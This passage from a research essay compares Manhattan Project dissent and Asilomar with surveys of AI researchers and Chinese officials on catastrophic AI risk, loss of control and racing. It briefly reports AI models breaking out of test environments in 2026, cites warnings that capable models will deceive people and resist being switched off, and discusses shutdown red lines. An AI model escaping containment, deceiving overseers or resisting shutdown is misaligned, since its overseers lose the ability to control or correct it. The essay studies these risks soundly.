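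In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared Germany would build one. When the head of his team told him that Germany had given up, he asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

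In a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rotblat explained why his colleagues had stayed. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work and planned to discuss its use afterwards. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral worries and left decisions about the bomb's use to other people. This is one man's recollection after forty years, but Robert Wilson, another Los Alamos physicist, said something similar in the documentary *The Day After Trinity*. He couldn't understand why he hadn't stopped when Germany surrendered, and said the idea hadn't been in the air.

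Ord suggests that some scientists might have quit if they had learned in 1942 that the German programme had ended. Their response in 1945 makes it doubtful that many would have. However, by 1945 they were close to finishing and the war with Japan continued, whereas in 1942 they would have had years of work ahead.

Scientists dissented more openly at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where they had finished most of their work on reactors and had time to think about what came next. In June 1945 a committee there under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. The committee wrote that its members knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". Much of the report's argument was nonetheless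 about American interests, since a country with crowded cities and concentrated industry had a lot to lose in a nuclear arms race.

Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman, and 70 scientists in Chicago had signed it by 17 July. The signers said that they had feared a German atomic attack and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility.

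Compton also had the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, poll 150 of its scientists on 12 July. Each chose one of five options:

| Option | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bombs in whatever way would best bring a prompt surrender with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
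| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the new weapons as secret as possible and don't use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

About 85% of the scientists rejected the first option, but 87% chose one of the three options that allowed full use in the end. The most popular answer was ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an empty island, a naval base or a city. Compton told Washington that this answer matched his own preference. A month earlier he had served with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence on a government panel that saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

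The poll of the Chicago scientists is better evidence of how they thought the government should use a finished bomb than of how much risk they would tolerate, because nobody asked them whether the project should stop or what chance of catastrophe they would accept. Their answers do show that working for a national mission hadn't made them agree, even while American soldiers were still dying.

Appeals to humanity didn't always favour restraint. Teller refused to sign Szilard's petition and told him in a letter that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince everyone that the next war would be fatal. Rhodes quotes the letter in his introduction to Serber's book.

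### What dissenters could say, and to whom

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, allowed scientists to know only what they needed for their own work. Oppenheimer won an exception, but only for discussion inside Los Alamos. A current staff member told Los Alamos National Laboratory that Oppenheimer believed people are more inspired when they know what they are working on.

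When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that their file was wrong, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going. They heard only that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. If he had been free to explain his reasons, his departure might have started an argument among them.

The Franck committee could send its classified report to the Secretary of War's office but not to newspapers, Congress or most other project scientists. Szilard gave his petition to Compton to pass up the chain of command. Groves held it until 1 August, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the army stopped him. Szilard had reason to be careful, because in 1942 Groves had drafted a letter asking for his internment as an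 enemy alien.

Secrecy also left the supporters of military use badly informed. Oppenheimer later admitted that his panel had known almost nothing about Japan's military situation. Its members did not know how close Japan was to surrender when they had to judge whether a demonstration could end the war.

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed to Roosevelt and Churchill that they tell the Soviet Union about the bomb to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt seemed interested, but Churchill rejected the idea. Soviet spies were already copying the project's secrets, so secrecy was less effective at keeping the bomb from Stalin than at keeping Bohr's proposal from the public.

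After Hiroshima, scientists could finally argue in public, and many campaigned for international control of atomic energy. In a November 1945 speech excerpted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Oppenheimer told former colleagues that atomic weapons were "a completely common problem" for everyone in the world. But he also gave a reason for having built the bomb that had nothing to do with Germany: "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing". Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) summarizes a study of these years in which Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical plans for control can win broad support, though that support may be weak and cynical.

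### Advising against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American intelligence hadn't expected a test so soon, as Houghton describes in a dissertation. Teller and others called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to pursue a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 all eight members present advised against it. Six wrote that the United States should never build the weapon, which "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

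This was two months after the Soviet test, so having a new nuclear rival hadn't made these scientists accept every risk. They also didn't think refusing would weaken the United States much. They doubted that the existing hydrogen bomb design would work, and they argued that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with atomic bombs. The same report recommended making more atomic weapons, including some for the battlefield. Someone with the same values who thought the Soviet Union was about to gain a decisive advantage might have advised Truman to go ahead.

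Truman overruled the committee in January 1950 and ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Days later, British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and in June the Korean War began. Fermi then helped with the calculations for the weapon he had called evil. Bethe, who had refused to join the programme, changed his mind after the war started. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that could work, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. He explained in 1954 that when an idea is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about its use afterwards.

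A stronger sense of national duty could explain these reversals, and the timing of Bethe's fits that explanation best. But the president had settled the policy and the weapon had become feasible, which could also explain them. Oppenheimer attributed his own reversal to the appeal of a good technical idea.

### Biologists with and without a national mission

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that transfer genes between organisms. They feared creating bacteria that could resist antibiotics or spread cancer-causing genes. Scientists in other countries respected the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, including Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. They kept the ban on the most dangerous experiments.

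This was close to shared-human framing in practice, with one profession protecting everybody from its own research. The scientists also gave up fairly little. The pause lasted months, covered only some experiments and didn't threaten any country's defence. The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

A month after Asilomar, the treaty banning biological weapons came into force. The Soviet Union had signed it but was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government admitted the truth only in 1992.

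Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, moved to the United States that year. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were also breaking the treaty. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in 1991. Alibek had an obvious reason to present himself as sincerely mistaken, but the belief he described resembles the Manhattan Project scientists' fear of Germany. In both cases, secrecy made it hard for scientists to discover that the rival was doing much less than they thought.

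Comparing these groups of biologists doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because the Soviet scientists worked for a state that could punish them for speaking, while most of those at Asilomar could postpone an experiment and keep their jobs. A national mission probably helped justify the Soviet programme, but coercion and secrecy could have kept it going among people who didn't believe in it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

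Most atomic scientists kept working after the threat of a German bomb, which had brought many of them to the project, disappeared. This is weak evidence that national-mission framing raised their risk tolerance, because curiosity, careers, momentum and the war with Japan also kept them there. Framing does not easily explain the differences between laboratories, since scientists in Chicago and Los Alamos served the same country in the same war. Those in Chicago had largely finished their part, while those at Los Alamos were working long hours towards a test. Senior advisers such as Compton and Fermi were also more closely tied to the government's decisions than Szilard was.

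The evidence about disclosure is stronger. Secrecy delayed Szilard's petition, hid Rotblat's reasons for leaving the project and kept the atmospheric ignition calculations from outside reviewers. It is harder to tell whether the scientists became less willing to speak, because the army often left them no choice.

AI researchers work under different conditions from Manhattan Project scientists, even though the Genesis Mission order compares its urgency and ambition with that project's. Most frontier AI developers are private firms with domestic competitors. Their staff may own valuable shares, so a researcher who opposes a pause could be protecting the country, the company or personal wealth. Manhattan Project scientists earned salaries and had no stake in selling bombs. Germany's surrender could remove their main rival, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing for customers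 if China stopped developing AI.

AI researchers also have much more freedom to object than the atomic scientists had. They have published many of their methods, outsiders can test released models, and an employee who resigns can usually say why, within the limits of a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy laws would therefore be a less convincing explanation for their silence than for Rotblat's.

The risks also differ in how well they can be calculated. Bethe could check Teller's fear of atmospheric ignition with known physics, and within hours most of the group agreed with Bethe. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for the chance that people will lose control of an advanced system, and their estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. A national mission can more easily influence beliefs about a risk that nobody can calculate, so the physicists' good judgement about ignition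 is little reassurance about AI.

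## What surveys of AI researchers show across countries

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous their work is, and several surveys have measured that disagreement. The surveys are less useful for comparing countries, because few include results by country, and those that do often group respondents by the country of their first degree, which may not be where they now work. None includes a question about what chance of catastrophe AI researchers would accept.

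### Estimates of extinction and greatest worries

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at major AI conferences or in journals. Respondents to one question estimated the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given far higher figures.

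Researchers with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10%, twice the figure for those from North America or Europe. But they were more hopeful when asked how human-level AI would turn out overall. Their median probability for an "extremely good" outcome was 15%, against 10% for North Americans, and they gave less weight to a moderately bad outcome. If researchers from one region simply took the danger less seriously, they should have been more optimistic on both questions. The regional figures also combine China with the rest of Asia.

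These answers are three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and promised the results "soon" in its *FAQ*, but they don't appear to be public yet.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) reports a survey run from University College London. The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and received 4,260 usable replies, or 4.3% of those invited. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 3,765 people who gave a country of work were spread across 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. About 77% worked in universities or research organizations. The survey was only in English.

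O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. They present this small share as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term dangers.

The 3% is a share of researchers, while the 5% is the probability that a typical researcher gave, so the same population could produce both results. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity might still name misinformation as their greatest worry because it is already happening. Another person might put extinction at 0.1% and name it anyway because nothing else would be as bad.

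The 3% for existential risk also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues drew their categories, because they counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together the three make up at most 8.4%, about as much as misinformation. The true total may be lower because one answer could fall into up to three categories. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have had a catastrophe in mind, such as an engineered pandemic.

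O'Donovan and colleagues also object, fairly, that asking for a probability, as the AI Impacts question does, treats researchers as forecasters and hides how unsure they are. But a question about worry doesn't measure risk tolerance either, since a worried researcher may still want to continue the work.

Only 0.2% of respondents, about seven people, named geopolitics as their greatest worry. Few researchers in 2024 seem to have regarded international rivalry as the main problem with AI, though we can't tell from this how many saw it as a reason to develop AI faster.

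### Trust in governments and militaries

Some researchers see their own country's institutions very differently from a rival's. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, conducted in September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey. Respondents rated how much they would trust each of five randomly chosen organizations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

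Scientific and international bodies scored highest. Non-governmental scientific organizations averaged 2.12, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Companies ranged from 1.50 for OpenAI to 0.50 for Baidu. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, less than half the 1.56 it got from the American public. They gave the Chinese military 0.30.

Splitting the answers by country of first degree gives a more complicated picture:

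| Trusted to shape AI in the public interest (0–3) | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Chinese government | 0.14 | 1.30 |
| US military | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Chinese military | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| Western technology companies | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| Chinese technology companies | 0.46 | 1.29 |

Researchers with Chinese degrees and those with American degrees both trusted the military of the country where they studied more than the other country's. The Chinese-educated group rated the US government about as highly as the American-educated group did, but the American-educated group had almost no trust in the Chinese government. Each government and military score in the table comes from only 14 to 27 people, so small differences mean little. The differences between the two groups' trust in the Chinese government and military are too large to plausibly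 be due to sampling chance.

Someone with so little trust in the Chinese government would probably mind a Chinese victory in AI more and might also expect Chinese developers to take less care. These views would raise *v* and *q* in the earlier sum, and so the risk that person would accept to stay ahead. But Zhang and colleagues didn't ask whether distrust has this effect.

Researchers from different regions disagreed about which governments to trust, but they don't appear to have disagreed much about AI safety research. About 68% of respondents wanted it to have more priority. After adjusting for gender and the type and location of workplace, researchers with US and European degrees scored about 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale than those with Asian degrees, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

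The 68% was up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016, but Zhang and colleagues had rewritten the definition of AI safety, which could explain some or all of the rise. The increase therefore doesn't show that talk of an AI race, which had spread between the two surveys, does no harm to safety work.

Respondents also rated 13 problems that companies and governments might need to manage over the next decade. Risks from US–China competition came last, at 1.77 out of 3. People with Chinese degrees gave it 2.26 and those with American degrees 1.90, but the Chinese group had only 17 people and the difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have considered the risk real but doubted that companies and governments could do much about it.

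### Military work and publication

If a sense of national duty were common among these researchers, it should show in their attitudes to defence work. Zhang and colleagues asked them whether they supported researchers in their own country working on three military or intelligence applications. Of those asked, 58% strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons that choose and fire on targets themselves, but only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% on software for military logistics.

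The effect of country of education again varied with the type of work. People with American degrees were more favourable to logistics work than those with Chinese degrees (0.77 against 0.38 on a scale from −2 to 2), but less favourable to surveillance (−0.34 against 0.21). Both groups opposed autonomous weapons on average.

Of all respondents asked about autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on them, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Saying so in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. The answers also concern a moral objection to a kind of weapon, and a researcher could hold that objection firmly while accepting a large risk of losing control of civilian AI.

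Zhang and colleagues report that a Georgetown University survey of AI professionals in the United States (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) likewise found more opposition to battlefield uses than to other defence work. Its title contrasts "cool projects" with "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine". As the first phrase suggests, people may join a defence project because the technical problem interests them, as some atomic scientists did, without feeling any duty to the country.

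In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", a serious discussion of a paper's ethical implications before releasing work that might do harm. About a third disagreed. Such a review could lead researchers to withhold details, so supporting it is not quite the same as supporting disclosure. But 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, which suggests they weren't endorsing national secrecy. Only 22% thought researchers must always share the trained model.

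Researchers with Asian degrees were more supportive of sharing trained models than those with North American degrees, at 4.04 against 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 5. They were not asked why, but they may have had commercial or academic reasons, such as depending more on models that other people had built.

### Who wants AI sooner

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that a preference for speed is a sign of high risk tolerance. Field emailed 1,090 people and surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. He asked when we should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ranged from never to as fast as possible.

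Respondents who wanted AGI sooner tended to be more confident that people could control it. Those who wanted it soon gave an average score of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. The first group apparently thought there was less danger, so their answers don't show that they would tolerate more of it.

Field thinks some of this disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In his survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and people who already worry about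 AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence.

At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks were overstated, since 77% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second.

Field's survey also randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts and asked for their views before and after. One text was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's essay on the AI race, and another was a magazine article that avoided discussing extinction. None of the texts clearly changed people's opinions. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text. By the formula for sample size given earlier, an experiment with groups that small can reliably detect only a huge difference, such as 70% agreement in one group and 30% in the other. Field was also comparing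 arguments about safety, and chose the Aschenbrenner excerpt for its vivid scenario. He didn't include a version of the same scenario without the rival for comparison.

At least one expert in the sample responded to a reading about AI risk with a national argument. In a free-text complaint about the reading, this expert objected to American restrictions on AI at a time when, in the expert's view, "enemy nations" were already overtaking the country.

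Believing that AGI is inevitable may be another reason why people can worry about AI and still want it developed quickly. In the London survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% compared with 1%).

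We would expect this if many researchers think stopping is futile (a high *r* in the earlier sum), a view that doesn't require loyalty to a country. The survey can't confirm that explanation, and the two findings may come from different believers, some frightened and others eager. Even so, a pollster who found that American researchers favoured speed would need to ask them about inevitability before attributing this to patriotism.

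Expected benefits can also lead people to accept more risk. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

A 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, came closer to asking about risk tolerance. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose the reverse. But respondents could decide for themselves what "acceptable" meant, so someone with a risk limit of one in a million and someone with a limit of 10% could both have joined the majority. Also, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so many may not have seen the choice as urgent.

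### Students in Beijing

Surveys of AI researchers include few people who work in China and report little about them separately. The best substitute is a survey of students who may become researchers or officials there. Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, through online forums open only to each university's students (*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 2024).

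Among the Chinese students surveyed, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems and 43% opposed it. American adults were much more supportive when pollsters asked them a similar question in 2023. Optimism seems a more natural explanation for the students' answers than a refusal to give up ground in a race, since 80% of them thought AI would do more good than harm, and a worldwide pause would have stopped American companies too.

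Fear of extinction doesn't explain support for the pause very well either. Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, so at least 18% supported a pause without agreeing that it could. They may have been thinking of surveillance, the risk students most often chose as their top concern.

The same students can seem complacent or alarmed about AI depending on how the question is worded. When asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, they ranked misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked AI risks by how concerning they were, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes.

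Of the students surveyed, 61% disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26% agreed. Disagreeing is close to seeing the danger as one shared by all humanity, although a student could also disagree because they think American companies are reckless and need restraining.

Corvino and Li question how candid the answers were. The survey was anonymous, but students gave their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment and may have worried that the authorities could trace them. Support for cooperation with the United States and the 85% support for government regulation of AI both matched official policy. Corvino and Li point out that Americans also favour regulation, so the 85% figure alone doesn't prove that students were saying what they thought the state wanted to hear. The pause question is probably less affected, because the government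 had no equally obvious preferred answer.

Surveys by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, which the scientist Zeng Yi runs, are consistent with this. Corvino and Li report that 27% of its Chinese respondents supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% supported a pause in all research on large AI models. If those were alternative answers to one question, about a third wanted some kind of pause, similar to the share among the students. Far more, 91%, wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. A separate survey of students and scholars in AI-related fields found that 76% believed human-level or stronger AI was possible, but most didn't expect it before 2050. People who expect it that late have little reason to support a pause now, even if their tolerance for risk is low.

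### Companies and universities

Researchers' views may differ more by employer than by nationality. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 thought that automating AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, was one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

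The company researchers said they discussed such scenarios regularly and their leaders encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress, and one said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some interviewees also described a selection effect, in which "deep believers" leave academia for the companies. Frontier developers may therefore employ many people who think the danger is real and work there anyway. Presumably some accept the risk and others expect to reduce it by being there, and neither motive requires a national mission.

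Of the 20 interview participants who clearly addressed disclosure, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. The most common reason they gave was to avoid helping competitors, followed by a shortage of computing power and the fear that others would copy or misuse the model. Field and colleagues do not list duty to a country among the reasons. Participants were divided over "red lines" that would trigger action by governments or developers, but nearly all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent.

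The researchers' evidence about other countries is thin, and they call it speculative. A professor from China said that people there mostly dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese companies wanted to make money from applications. Participants reported similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom. If these reports are right, views on an intelligence explosion in China and Germany are closer to each other than to views in Silicon Valley.

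### Why country is a poor stand-in for framing

If a future survey found that researchers in China were more willing to accept catastrophic risk than those in the United States, it would still be hard to attribute the difference to what their governments say about AI.

Migration is one reason it is hard to compare researchers by country. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, 39% of respondents had a first degree from Asia but only 12% worked there. Of the 66 people who rated the Chinese military, 60 did their research in the United States. A Chinese graduate in California grew up with one country's official rhetoric and now hears another's every day, and people who emigrate may never have been typical of their compatriots.

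The language of a survey affects who answers and how they understand the questions. The London survey could reach only researchers who publish and answer in English, and they probably have more foreign colleagues than most researchers do. Corvino and Li, working in Chinese, couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI". A student answering in Chinese might picture a powerful chatbot, while an American asked about "transformative AI" might picture a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

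Differences between groups within a country can also be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of American voters in a national poll agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed the following year. Comparing the Beijing students with American voters therefore mixes the difference between countries with the difference between elite students and everybody else. A sample with many company staff from one country and many academics from another would have the same flaw.

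Optimism about AI and fear of reprisal would affect survey answers in ways that are hard to separate from the effect of framing. A researcher in a country that is optimistic about AI may accept more risk because they expect more benefit. If they also feel obliged to repeat the official line, their answers will reflect the government's framing whether or not they believe it.

Asking the same researchers the same questions before and after their government began describing AI as a race would be more informative than comparing countries, because it would at least hold education and nationality constant. Apart from the 2025 interviews, the surveys of researchers with published results by country or sector date from 2024 or earlier, before the American Action Plan and the Genesis Mission. In a 2026 MIT survey about which risks and parts of society deserve priority, 272 international AI experts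 named national security as one of the three sectors most vulnerable to AI.

### Asking about acceptable risk

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) asked national security practitioners both how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept. It surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts between April and July 2026. About 87% had worked for the US government, and the median time in US government work across the whole sample was ten years.

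In the survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), respondents estimated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, and gave the level of risk they considered acceptable for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their acceptable level. Unlike the surveys of AI researchers, this one tied risk tolerance directly to a national goal.

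Respondents often set strict limits. Only 40% thought a catastrophe by 2050 was at least 5% likely. If this figure and the 61% describe roughly the same people, at least a fifth must have expected a risk below 5% that still met or exceeded their limit. A career in national security evidently doesn't make everyone willing to risk catastrophe for a lead. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also found deep disagreement over the acceptable level, and the 61% includes people whose estimate exactly equalled their limit.

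The sample may lean towards caution. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, supported the survey, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer over 70 questions about it. But the survey closed before several incidents in July and August 2026 in which AI models broke out of their test environments, and its lead author expects that these would have influenced the results.

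The threshold question mentioned American leadership to everyone, so the answers can't show whether that goal raised or lowered the risk people would accept. The published results also don't show whether respondents with a stronger sense of duty to the country set higher limits. The institute has invited other researchers to analyse the data, so someone could at least check whether people with 20 years in government tolerate more risk than those with none.

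## How Chinese scientists, companies and officials combine national purpose with warnings about AI

Surveys cover few researchers in China, so most evidence about their views comes from public statements by scientists, executives and officials. China plans to lead the world in AI, yet several people in senior posts there, including President Xi Jinping, have warned that AI could escape human control. Their warnings are evidence against the simplest worry about national-mission framing, that national purpose replaces caution, but hardly any of them have asked China to slow down.

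### Xi's warning about loss of control

On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and linked it to the five-year plan that began this year. He said China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan set a goal of about that amount for 2030, though officials may not be counting the same industries.

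He also said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist at a Berlin research institute, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk from AI in particular. Other Chinese officials had raised it earlier. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that wants an international halt to superintelligence development.

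Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for a global governance framework with an important role for the United Nations. He said China would make sure AI developed "with both speed and stability", and didn't ask anyone to slow down. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which was probably aimed at American limits on chip sales.

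This national purpose differs from the one in race models. Xi named no rival, and a leader can want AI to make the country richer without thinking that another country's success would be a disaster. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment similarly says that Xi sees AI as useful to a huge number of industries, while Americans judge each development by whether it brings AGI closer. Enmity could therefore be low even where national purpose is strong.

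People in China are also more hopeful about AI than Americans are, which could make them willing to accept more risk. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 69% of people in China and 35% of Americans said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks.

Xi may not have meant "loss of control" in the sense AI safety researchers use. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that didn't mention human extinction. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes his greatest concern as deepfakes and influence operations disturbing social stability, followed by cyber threats.

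### What scientists in state-backed posts ask for

Some Chinese scientists have been much more explicit. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, and MIRI quotes Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who both help lead China's AI safety institute.

| Scientist | Post | Warning | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | By about 2045, machines will be able to do anything people can, and much faster | Invest as much in managing risks as in development |
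| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety work is falling behind capabilities | Make equal progress on both |
| Zhang Bo | Dean of Tsinghua University's AI institute | People will lose control of machines more intelligent than they are | Restrict such machines, test systems thoroughly and agree global standards |
| Zeng Yi | Director of an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI could cause human extinction, and nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe | Pause giant AI experiments (in 2023) |
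| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University | Models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough | Pay attention to existential risks |

Huang and Zeng both signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Chinese developers were well behind at the time, so a pause would have held back American companies first and given Chinese ones time to catch up. Because a patriotic Chinese scientist could sign without doing the country much harm, the signatures are weak evidence that either man would put caution ahead of national progress.

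In a 2025 interview, Huang said he would rather speed up work on defences than slow down work on capabilities. He said nobody should blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp when they could build a stronger shield. Logogram observes that his own academy hasn't been a major producer of safety research. Huang has also described AGI as a future guardian of human civilization that could help people overcome climate change and the limits of their bodies. He argues for continuing partly because of the benefits to humanity, so national purpose may not be what makes him reluctant to slow down.

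Zhou calls his principle the "AI-45° Law" because he thinks progress should follow a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. Taken literally, it would require developers to hold back capabilities whenever safety lagged. Zhou's remedy has instead been more safety research, and his laboratory does some of the best in China.

Zhang Bo has worried about control for longer than most. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines became about as intelligent as humans, but had "already lost control" of quite rudimentary ones. His proposed restrictions on machines that surpass human intelligence would bind Chinese developers too. (He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.)

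The requests that would most constrain Chinese work come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the 2023 statement, which proposed "red lines" and would require developers to shut down every copy of a system that crossed one. Developers would also have to satisfy regulators during training that their most advanced models wouldn't cross these lines, and spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao signed the dialogues' 2024 statement, as did Zhang HongJiang, then chairman of the Beijing academy. These rules could slow Chinese companies considerably, but they would apply to American ones too. Neither Logogram nor MIRI quotes any of the scientists asking China to slow down alone.

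### Comparing Chinese and American statements

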